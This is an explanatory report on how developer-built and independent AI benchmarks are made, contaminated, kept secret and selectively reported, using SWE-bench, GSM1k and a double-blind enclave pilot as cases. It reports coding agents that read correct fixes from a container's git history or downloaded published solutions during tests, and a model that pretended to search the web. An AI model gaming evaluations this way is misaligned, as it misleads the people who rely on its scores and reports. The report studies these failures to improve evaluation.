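# Developer-built and independent AI benchmarks: how well they have predicted real behavior

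## Who builds, runs and reports AI benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. AI companies advertise new models with benchmark scores, customers consult the scores before buying, and the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the criteria for classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Researchers keep building new benchmarks. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) counts 6,181 papers whose main contribution was a new benchmark, test dataset or test environment, out of roughly 66,000 that six leading conferences accepted between 2023 and 2026.

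Some of the best-known AI benchmarks come from the companies that train the models. These companies have a motive to write benchmarks on which their own models score well, but they also have money, usage data and knowledge of their models that outsiders lack. Evidence is needed to tell whether the motive or these advantages matter more.

### One task, from question to score

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming problems that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). One of them concerns sympy, a free Python library for algebra. A user had reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable named kern before giving it a value.

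The model under test receives the text of that bug report and the whole codebase as it stood before the maintainers fixed the bug. SWE-bench codebases average 438,000 lines, so the model needs a way to find the relevant code. It does this through a harness, which consists of the software, prompts and tools that a tester uses to run a model. One popular harness, SWE-Agent, displays a file a hundred lines at a time, searches for strings, and checks edits for coding errors. The model explores the code, edits it, and submits the changes as a patch.

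Then a program applies the patch and runs tests that the model never saw. One of them, which came with the human fix, checks that kernS now turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right formula. It failed on the old code and must pass on the new code. Other tests passed before the patch and must still pass, so a model gets no credit for fixing one function by breaking another. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. In the first trials, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

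OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the kernS problem as a sound task and contrasts it with a bad one. In the bad task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that the software ignores a certain setting and asks whether this is a misunderstanding. The hidden test requires the repaired code to print a warning in the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the model cannot read, so a competent fix would fail.

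The harness can affect a score even more than a bad task can. OpenAI points out that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

### Five roles

Producing a benchmark result involves writing the tasks, funding the work, running the model, publishing the result and, ideally, checking that the tasks are fair. One organisation can do all five jobs, but several often share them, so asking only who made a benchmark is too coarse.

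A benchmark is developer-built if a company that trains the models under test wrote or substantially rebuilt it, and independent if its writers train none of those models. Funding does not affect the classification. For example, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, counts as independent because the nonprofit Epoch AI built it, even though OpenAI paid for it.

In a first-party evaluation, the model's developer runs the test and reports the result; in a third-party evaluation, someone else does. The two can produce different scores for the same model without anyone cheating, so readers need to know who produced a score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 57.6% in its developer's evaluation and 33% in Epoch's, which used a different harness. Evaluators may also use different numbers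 of questions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page uses only the 484 of the test's 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own machines. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* page is a university's leaderboard for the same test. The SWE-bench website marks the runs that its own team performed or checked, and its default view shows results for models run in the same harness.

Checking the test itself gets the least attention of the five jobs, but it can change a benchmark a great deal. OpenAI had 93 Python programmers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and removed every task in which any of the three saw a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of them. OpenAI admits the rule was probably too strict, but it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. Brand and Denain then read 40 of the remaining tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of the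 40 invalid and estimated from this that 5 to 10% of all the remaining tasks were faulty.

### The kinds of builder

AI developers have built benchmarks for years. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. OpenAI wrote every problem by hand because it had trained its models on a large part of GitHub, which contained solutions to most existing problems. An outsider would have had to guess what the training data included.

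GDPval, also from OpenAI, shows how much expert work a well-funded developer can pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task takes such a professional seven hours on average and went through about five human reviews. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, and took over an hour per comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first, and graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. This is real evidence against bias toward OpenAI's own models, but it is a single result and doesn't rule out subtler bias. OpenAI chose the occupations and the conditions, and it ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer interface while giving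 its own models a different set of tools. The graders may also have recognised some models by their style, a limitation listed in the paper.

Universities usually have less money to spend and reuse existing material. MMLU, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, became a standard test for language models. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For SWE-bench, researchers at Princeton and Chicago collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects and filtered them mostly with software. They kept a change if the maintainers had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it made at least one failing test pass.

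Data companies, which sell training data and human labelling to AI developers, have more recently started building benchmarks. Scale AI is the main example. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale bought private code from startups to get programming problems that no model was likely to have been trained on. The benchmark has 1,865 problems, of which 731 are public. Another 276 come from the purchased code, and Scale publishes only the scores on them. Scale keeps the remaining 858 from the public as a held-out set.

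Nonprofit evaluators include Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and often runs other people's tests; METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own; and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. The British government runs the AI Security Institute. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) classes the reports of the institute, METR and Apollo as cooperative evaluations. Evaluators of this kind often work with the developer whose model they test.

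These categories overlap, most clearly in the SWE-bench family. Academics wrote the original benchmark. OpenAI filtered it with their help to make SWE-bench Verified, which is therefore developer-built even though nobody at OpenAI wrote the underlying problems. Scale AI then used the same format for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI has since audited both successors and withdrawn its support for them, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

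### Three strengths of prediction

For people outside the laboratory, the most important quality of a test is its predictive validity, or how well its results predict what the model does outside the test. Benchmark builders seldom examine this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and that 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

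A benchmark can predict real behavior in a stronger or weaker sense. The weakest is ranking models correctly, so that the model with the better score is also better in use. Researchers usually measure this with rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is higher the more closely two lists put the same models in the same order. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took old public conversations, had five OpenAI models write new replies, and compared the failures in those replies with the models' failures in actual use. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 across 18 kinds of failure, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

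A developer about to replace one version of a model with the next needs to know the direction of change, for example whether the new version will invent facts more or less often than the old one. A benchmark can rank models well overall and still get this direction wrong. Suppose ten developers each have an old and a new version, and a benchmark ranks models from different developers correctly against each other but reverses each developer's two versions. Its rank correlation across the twenty models is still 0.985, even though it gets the direction of change wrong for all ten developers.

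In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use "rate calibration" to mean predicting how often a behavior actually occurs. They rank it as the most ambitious measure of success, because accurate rates also give the direction of change. They also report a large error in their own forecasts. For "calculator hacking", in which a model pretends to search the web when it is only doing arithmetic, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

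These standards can differ widely. Suppose a library wants a chatbot that does not make up sources. It asks each of three chatbots 1,000 trick questions, and later records what happens when its readers use them.

| Chatbot | Invents a source in the test | Rate the test implies, per 100,000 | Rate among readers, per 100,000 | Test too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 200 times |
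| B | 80 of 1,000 | 8,000 | 25 | 320 times |
| C | 200 of 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 500 times |

The test ranks the chatbots perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1, so it works for choosing between them. It is useless for forecasting how many complaints the staff will have to handle, because readers rarely ask trick questions. No single correction factor would fix the forecast, since the size of the error differs between chatbots. This problem can arise without anyone doing anything wrong, and whether the test succeeds depends on whether its user wants to choose a chatbot or predict complaints.

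### What a fair comparison of builders would need

Developer-built and independent benchmarks differ in many ways besides who built them. If one group predicts real use better than the other, that alone doesn't show that the builder made the difference.

Benchmarks differ in subject, and some behavior is easier to predict. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that tests of common sense helped to predict whether a model could follow a character's mistaken beliefs, but did poorly at predicting how it would handle sarcasm. A developer or independent group that chose a more predictable subject would therefore seem better at building benchmarks. Age matters too, because an older test has had more time to end up in training data, and models have had more time to approach its maximum score.

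When every model scores near the top or the bottom of a benchmark, small accidents decide the order. In the early SWE-bench results, where scores were near the bottom, the gap between Claude 2 and GPT-4-turbo was about 15 problems out of 2,294. Format can also distort results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that benchmarks with a shared design, such as the same type of score, sometimes agree with each other more closely than benchmarks on the same subject do. A multiple-choice exam could appear to predict real work poorly just because that work isn't multiple choice.

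Three kinds of builder have produced versions of SWE-bench, but the versions contain different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't cleanly isolate the builder's effect. Human-written fixes average 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original and 107.4 lines across 4.1 files in Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, so a lower score on Pro is not evidence about Scale AI as a builder. OpenAI's filtering of the original tasks raised the score of its own GPT-4o from 16% to 33.2%, which could look self-serving. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filtering removed impossible tasks.

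A fair study would compare pairs of benchmarks that match in subject, age, format and difficulty but differ in who built them, with enough pairs that one unusually good team could not decide the result. It would run the same models through the same harness and adjust for general ability, since strong models tend to do well at everything and almost any two tests will therefore agree to some extent. Gevers and Daelemans used a similar design to compare original benchmarks with revised ones. They ran 23 models on four well-known benchmarks, revised versions of the same four, and eight further tasks, and adjusted for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests. The revised versions ranked the models in mostly the same order as the originals and predicted performance on the further tasks no better. Much of this method could be reused to compare developer-built benchmarks with independent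 ones, but the study would also need a measure of real use, because the eight further tasks were themselves small written tests.

Existing comparisons of developers and third parties tend to cover how fully they report rather than how well they write tests. Reuel and colleagues graded both groups' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and energy use, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Some of that gap comes from the method. A developer who published nothing on a topic scored zero, while outside studies entered the sample because they had examined the topic, and the papers among them had to have passed peer review.

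Two further obstacles are harder to remove through better study design. First, developers hold the records of real use and, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, usually cannot share private conversations with outsiders. Any forecast of rates must therefore be checked against data held by one of the parties being compared. Second, developers do not publish all their tests. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five builders of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that for their own safety decisions they relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are a small sample, but if they are typical, a comparison of published benchmarks would leave out the tests that developers trust most.

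## Leaked test questions and ways to keep them secret

A benchmark can predict how a model will handle new problems only if the benchmark's own problems are new to the model. If the model has already seen the questions or answers, part of its score comes from memory. Researchers call this prior exposure "contamination." It can happen during training, or during the test if the model finds the answers. It doesn't require dishonesty, because developers train models on much of the public internet, and most benchmarks and their source material are publicly available there.

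Contamination can make rankings unreliable for buyers because it may not raise every model's score equally. Developers train on different data and filter it with different care, so a leak may help one model a lot and another not at all.

### How questions reach the training data

Test questions leak most simply through public web pages. SWE-bench is badly exposed because the fixes for its bugs were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, and the projects later described many of them in release notes. A developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on the answers. OpenAI wrote the HumanEval problems by hand, so they avoided this problem until OpenAI published them.

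Test questions can also get into training data in reworded form. In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model, with a detailed account of its training data. The data included QA-base, a collection of reworded questions from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. Many benchmarks have one set of questions that developers may train on and another for the test. QA-base was meant to contain only the first kind, so the consortium's software selected the portions labelled "train".

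That rule failed on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. GPQA has no practice portion, only a single portion of test questions, which Hugging Face, the site where developers share datasets, labels "train" by default. As a result, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) admit in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, reworded GPQA questions went into the training data in both languages. When they checked the rest of QA-base, they found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

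The leak was hard to see from the scores. During the later part of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, a gain of 11.1 points. But its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period, and its score on a group of science and mathematics subjects from MMLU rose by 9.0. All of QA-base, including the leaked questions, made up about 0.05% of the data for that stage. Outsiders discovered the leak by reading the published dataset.

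By then, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had reported the contaminated GPQA Diamond score, which put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture. The lead could have come from the leak, better training or both, and separating them would take a second training run without the leaked questions. The consortium dropped GPQA and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. The Decoder later reported that the company Ellamind had also confirmed the model's results on test data it had kept private. But Ellamind belongs to the consortium and has employees on the model's core team, so this wasn't an outside check.

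GPQA is an independent benchmark, and its questions leaked because of a labelling quirk and careless data handling. People know about the leak only because the consortium was open. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders could not find the same mistake there.

The other 21 sources in QA-base raise a subtler problem. Training on practice questions is allowed, but it can raise a benchmark score by more than it raises ability on other work. Droste and colleagues point to similar material in the training data of two other models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the term "shallow generalization" for benchmark-specific gains that come from training on examples typical of that benchmark. The paper reports searches of Olmo 3's public training data and experiments in which the researchers trained models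 further on benchmark-like examples. It concludes that modern training data contains material that works like samples from major reasoning benchmarks, even where nobody has copied a test question.

It is debatable whether this should count as contamination. A student who works through old exams learns some of the subject as well as the format. The practice will also help a customer whose problems look like the benchmark's, but the benchmark will mispredict performance on work that looks different.

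Running a test can also leak its questions. Most outsiders reach commercial models through an API, a connection that sends each question to the developer's computers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students who take the SAT remember only some of the questions, whereas an API call gives the developer the complete text, which it may log and which may end up in later training data. The paper describes this as a possibility and doesn't document a case of a developer doing it. Some developers have access to the questions by agreement, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, and so don't need logs.

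### Answers found during the test

An AI agent with a command line or a web browser can look for the answer while it works. This was easy in SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench. Each task ran in a container, a sealed copy of a project with the software needed to run it. The container included the project's .git folder, which recorded every change to the code, including the correct fix.

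Datacurve, a company promoting its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, examined records of such runs and reported that Claude models had read the answer from the history, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve flagged more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as cheating. In those runs, the agent listed the project's past and future changes, opened the one that fixed the bug and pasted it into its submission. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with a competing benchmark, but anyone can check whether a container includes the history.

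For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, removed the history while the agent worked and restored it only for grading. It also blocked the agent's access to GitHub, where the same fixes are public. The center warns that the standard containers may still have the flaw, so two testers could run the same benchmark when only one tester's agent has access to the answers. It also expects that stronger models may find other ways around the rules.

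In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis removed its version of SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents and added DeepSWE. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a newsletter article, says DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro both there and in the company's general intelligence index. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists the change but gives no reason. Datacurve had publicised its findings only around the end of May, so they may have influenced the decision. Other possible reasons are that, according to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and many of the test's tasks were faulty.

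Artificial Analysis has since added checks for answers taken from outside the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, a second AI model reads every command and response in each successful attempt. If the agent downloaded the published solution or reported a number it never calculated, the attempt scores zero. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out keeps its points.

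These checks depend on the judge noticing when an agent has copied a fix, and copying can be hard to distinguish from legitimate research. Agents need the internet to install software and read manuals, so blocking it altogether would stop them from finding fixes online but make the test less like real programming. However, a programmer can't look up the fix for a new bug, because nobody has written it yet. A benchmark score that includes copied fixes is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will work for a customer.

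### Four ways to detect a leak

The most common way to detect leaked questions is to search for runs of, say, eight consecutive words that occur in both the test and the training data. Searching for longer runs misses lightly edited copies, and searching for shorter ones produces false alarms. Suppose a test asks: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 26. Four texts in the training data could help a model in different ways.

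| Text in the training data | Shares eight words in a row with the question | Gives away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question word for word, followed by "26" | Yes | Yes |
| "Seventy rolls have gone from a bakery that baked twelve trays of eight. How many remain? 26." | No | Yes |
| "Ein Bäcker füllt 12 Bleche mit je 8 Brötchen und verkauft 70. Wie viele bleiben übrig? 26." | No | Yes |
| "A florist fills 9 vases with 6 roses each and sells 40 roses. How many roses are left? 14." | No | No, but it teaches the method |

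The search catches only the word-for-word copy. In the Soofi case, one of the consortium's remedies is to screen its final training data for overlapping runs of words. Such a search could easily miss the reworded and machine-translated questions that leaked. Droste and colleagues now also check each portion of a dataset against its original publication instead of trusting its label, which is a better-targeted remedy.

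A more basic limitation of overlap searches is that they require the training data. A developer can run one on its own model, but outsiders can run them only on the few models whose developers publish their data.

Marker strings, often called canary strings, are an easier precaution. The builder of a benchmark puts the same long, random sequence of characters into every file. Developers can then delete any page that contains it from their training data, and a tester can ask a finished model to complete the sequence. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on some page with the marker. A model that fails may still have trained on the questions, since people copy them without the marker. Builders also can't mark text that was already public, such as the GitHub fixes behind SWE-bench. Markers can even backfire, because an agent might find the solution by searching the web for a task's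 marker string. Artificial Analysis lists this method in the instructions it gives its AI judge.

Memory probes can check for leaked questions without access to the training data. The tester gives the model part of a question, or only the question's catalogue number, and asks for the rest. A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so a question may have leaked even if the model can't complete it. Even when the model does recite the question, the probe doesn't show whether that memory affected the score.

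A twin test comes closest to measuring that effect: the builder writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty, keeps them secret and compares each model's scores on the old and new sets. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Scale AI built in 2024 as a twin of OpenAI's GSM8k, a 2021 set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and Scale AI matched them to the originals on features such as the number of solution steps and the share of people who could solve them.

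Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the study and 8 in the final one. Microsoft's Phi models and those from the French company Mistral showed drops at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Drops also tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the exact wording of GSM8k questions, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. Even the models with the largest drops had learned some arithmetic, since they solved many of the new problems.

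OpenAI wrote the leaked benchmark, yet its leading models showed no clear benefit from the leak. A developer that builds a benchmark at least knows which questions to keep out of its training data, but once it publishes them, it can't make other developers exclude them too.

The GSM1k results are now dated, and the limits of the method matter more today. First, if a model solves about 80% of the problems, its scores on two tests of around 1,200 questions each can differ by about three points by chance, so a drop of eight points is meaningful but a drop of two may not be. Second, the best models were solving over 95% of GSM8k by mid-2024, which left little room for a gap. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes an effect that is harder to deal with. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8k would do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k, because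 GSM1k copies that style. A small gap between the two scores is good evidence that the model didn't memorise the answers, but it doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic in an unfamiliar form.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public test of whether models had memorized a developer-built benchmark is OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench that OpenAI produced in 2024. OpenAI became suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible because the hidden tests required details that the task descriptions left out.

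One of these tasks comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. To pass, the new code had to include a setting named "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a setting might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, so it had evidently learned about later versions of the software in training. OpenAI could read this reasoning in full but showed its customers only summaries, so an outside tester would have had trouble finding the same clue.

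OpenAI then used GPT-5 to automatically question three other models about the tasks: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the catalogue number, the description, the human fix and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to draw out any details of the task that the models could reproduce. It adapted its approach to the earlier replies, and could change its questions, change the model's standing instructions or write the opening words of the model's answer.

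After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the turn had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A further judge checked the strong cases for questions in which GPT-5 had given away the answer, a real risk because GPT-5 had access to it. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the strong examples they published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received a task's catalogue number and a short piece of its description, and supplied the exact condition that the human fix had added to Django's login code. Given only the number of another Django task, Gemini described the bug, which let usernames end in an invisible line break, and gave the corrected pattern for checking them. Claude named the right file and function in Astropy, a library for astronomers, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.

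These examples vary in strength. The Astropy fix only deleted lines, and Claude quoted those lines, which are in the code that a model receives when it takes the test. GPT-5's question had also mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion. The exchange shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but it is weak evidence that Claude knew the solution. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini examples are stronger because both models produced code that the fix introduced. They could, however, have learned it from newer versions of Django without seeing SWE-bench. Gemini's ability to match a catalogue number to a bug does suggest exposure to the benchmark or its labels, though.

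The probe does not measure how many points contamination adds to a score. OpenAI says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it published neither the size of the effect nor the number of tasks each model could recall. The 31 suspicious tasks give a rough sense of scale, since they make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so memory on that scale could matter as much as half a year of progress. But GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by good guessing, and memory may also have helped it with other tasks, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 6.2 points.

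A better estimate would come from comparing a model's results on tasks it could recall with its results on equally difficult tasks it couldn't. Better still, a developer could train two small models that differ only in whether their training data included the benchmark. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial company's training data.

The choice of models also prevents the audit from showing which company's models had the worst contamination. OpenAI left out reasoning models, which generate lengthy reasoning before answering, and acknowledges that the three models it chose probably differed in ability. A more capable model may just be better at following requests to recite.

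OpenAI had some reason to keep quiet, since the audit discredited a benchmark that carried its name and cast doubt on its own model's score. It published the audit anyway, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. In the audit, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The February probe had found fewer and milder cases of leakage in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew its support for Pro because of faulty tasks.

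### Hiding, replacing and explaining the questions

The obvious remedy is to hide some of the questions. If a model does much better on a benchmark's public questions than on hidden ones of equal difficulty, contamination is a likely reason. But some "held-out" questions are better protected than others. According to Scale AI's page for SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's held-out tasks come from public code repositories. Scale AI has kept secret which bugs it chose and how it described them, but the original code and fixes are still on the internet. The tasks it built from startups' private code are better protected.

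Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has not released the 132 tasks in its FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark. But the tasks require changes to real open-source projects, and the original changes are public, so Artificial Analysis checks whether agents looked them up.

Another remedy is to replace the questions before models can train on them. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none out of ten recent ones. The sample is small, and the recent problems may have been harder, but such a large gap is hard to explain without memorization. Some benchmark builders have a program generate new questions from a template for every run, although a model can learn the template.

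Replacing questions is expensive when experts must write them, so a developer's money helps. OpenAI offers GDPval, whose tasks were written privately, as an example of the approach it now favours. Frequent replacement also makes progress harder to follow, because a change in the test can change a model's score. Artificial Analysis' coding index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. Artificial Analysis also added AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows with a private set of questions, to its general index.

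Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answer key and scoring thresholds private but making its design public, including what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

They use the SAT as their model. The College Board keeps upcoming questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, so a university can judge the exam without seeing the next one. The AI benchmarks they examine fall short in different ways. Stanford's HELM publishes everything, including its prompts, so it is open to contamination. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards disclose only broad categories of task, which protects the questions but means readers have to trust the company.

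Part of the case for hiding a benchmark's content comes from economic theory. Truong and colleagues treat benchmarking as a game in which the builder chooses how to score models and the developer then decides where to put its effort. If the developer knows that coding counts for 80% of the score and writing for 20%, it will concentrate on coding. If the builder instead announces that it will choose at random between those weights and the reverse, a cautious developer will work on both. In one version of the game, random weights can beat the best fully open scheme when the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the builder about its own strengths.

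The case for keeping test questions secret depends on how developers would use them. Secrecy is valuable if developers would use the questions to game the test, but it gives up a benefit of openness if they would use them to find and fix real weaknesses. Developers probably do both, sometimes at the same company.

Errors in the questions are a bigger problem for this proposal. Outside researchers found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. If the questions were private, a builder would have to give trusted reviewers access or find its mistakes alone, and a published description of the design would not show that a particular answer key was wrong.

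### The double-blind pilot

Hidden questions still have to reach the model. If the evaluator sends them through an API, the developer could record them. If the developer instead gives the evaluator the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), it risks losing its most valuable property. Google says it has long protected outside evaluators' questions through contracts and a policy of not logging them, but evaluators have to trust Google to honor those commitments.

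In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation that relied on hardware and encryption instead. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model more than a year old.

The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the people who run the machine cannot read them. An enclave can produce a cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Each side can therefore check that the program will not copy anything out before giving it any secrets.

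PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the process. Google submitted the model, and the evaluators submitted their questions and the code for running them. After the parties approved the job, the enclave ran the model on the questions. The evaluators never received the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the model's responses.

Two organisations acted as evaluators, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, went first and used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own unreleased questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried PySyft in 2024, but neither the model nor the questions were secret. The model was GPT-2,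 which OpenAI had released to the public years before, and the questions came from a public biology dataset.

Neither announcement includes a score, and both refer readers to a joint technical report for details. They describe how two parties with real secrets completed a test without exchanging them. That removes a practical obstacle, especially for government bodies, whose questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be too sensitive to send to a company.

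The pilot still required some trust in Google. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, and OpenMined thanks Google for early support of PySyft. Encryption removes the need to trust the owner of the machines only if the hardware and software have no exploitable flaw. Repeating the pilot on another company's cloud would make the demonstration more convincing.

Even a perfect enclave protects questions only after they enter it. It can't show that the questions were new to the model, because someone may have already sent them through an ordinary API, or the training data may have contained close paraphrases, as it did with Soofi S. It also can't show that the answer key is right or that the questions resemble what users ask. Unless someone checks, a developer could also submit a different version of the model from the one it sells.

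## Selective reporting of scores

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still run a sound test in ten different ways and publish only the best result. Even if every number in the developer's report is true, a buyer who compares those numbers with a rival's can pick the worse model.

### True scores that mislead

The simplest form of selective reporting is choosing which benchmark scores to publish. Suppose three equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and luck decides which comes first on each. Each model will win six or seven on average, so each developer can publish a table in which its own model wins every row. According to *GardenBench* (2026), developers normally run new models on a set of specialised benchmarks, use the results to show the models' strengths, and can leave out the rest. Academic researchers have the same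 freedom. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) cites a study in which the choice of datasets alone could make a large share of the competing methods look "best in class."

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tries to measure how much selective reporting distorts comparisons between models. The researchers took known scores for 30 models, deleted about three quarters of them, and ranked the models on the rest. When they deleted scores at random, models moved an average of 3.7 places from their original ranks. When they made high scores much more likely to be kept, as would happen if developers hid poor results, models moved an average of 5.0 places. The researchers had to invent this pattern of missing scores because nobody outside the companies knows which scores have been withheld.

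A developer also decides how many attempts to allow. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task, it scores 40% with one attempt. If it gets three independent attempts and needs only one success, it scores 78%, because it fails a task only when all three attempts fail (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). Both scores are legitimate, but they aren't comparable.

Developers can also be selective about which prompt they use for the scores they report. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The researchers ran the models with many differently worded prompts and found that most of the published scores were above the median of the scores they obtained. They call this "prompt hacking", after p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until something looks significant. Neither requires bad intent.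 A developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best while it was building the model.

Finally, a developer can make its model look better by testing competing models badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that reported that reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) had improved a model's reasoning. The improvements disappeared in the replication, and the papers' "before" scores were much lower than those other people had already reported for the same models.

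### The best of 27 equal models

The choice between variants of a model needs some arithmetic, because it can raise a score even when the variants are identical.

Suppose a developer submits N copies of one model to a test. Each copy's score is the true score plus a random error, whose typical size is called the standard error. The average of the N scores will be close to the true score, but the highest will usually be too high because the developer has picked the copy with the most favorable error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected gain over the true score is as follows.

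| Copies tested | Best score beats the average by (standard errors) | Gain in points, if the standard error is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The figure for 27 copies can be checked roughly. About 2.3% of draws from a bell curve land more than two standard errors above the average, so the chance that none of 27 draws does is 0.977 to the power of 27, or about 53%. The best copy therefore has about a 47% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above the true score.

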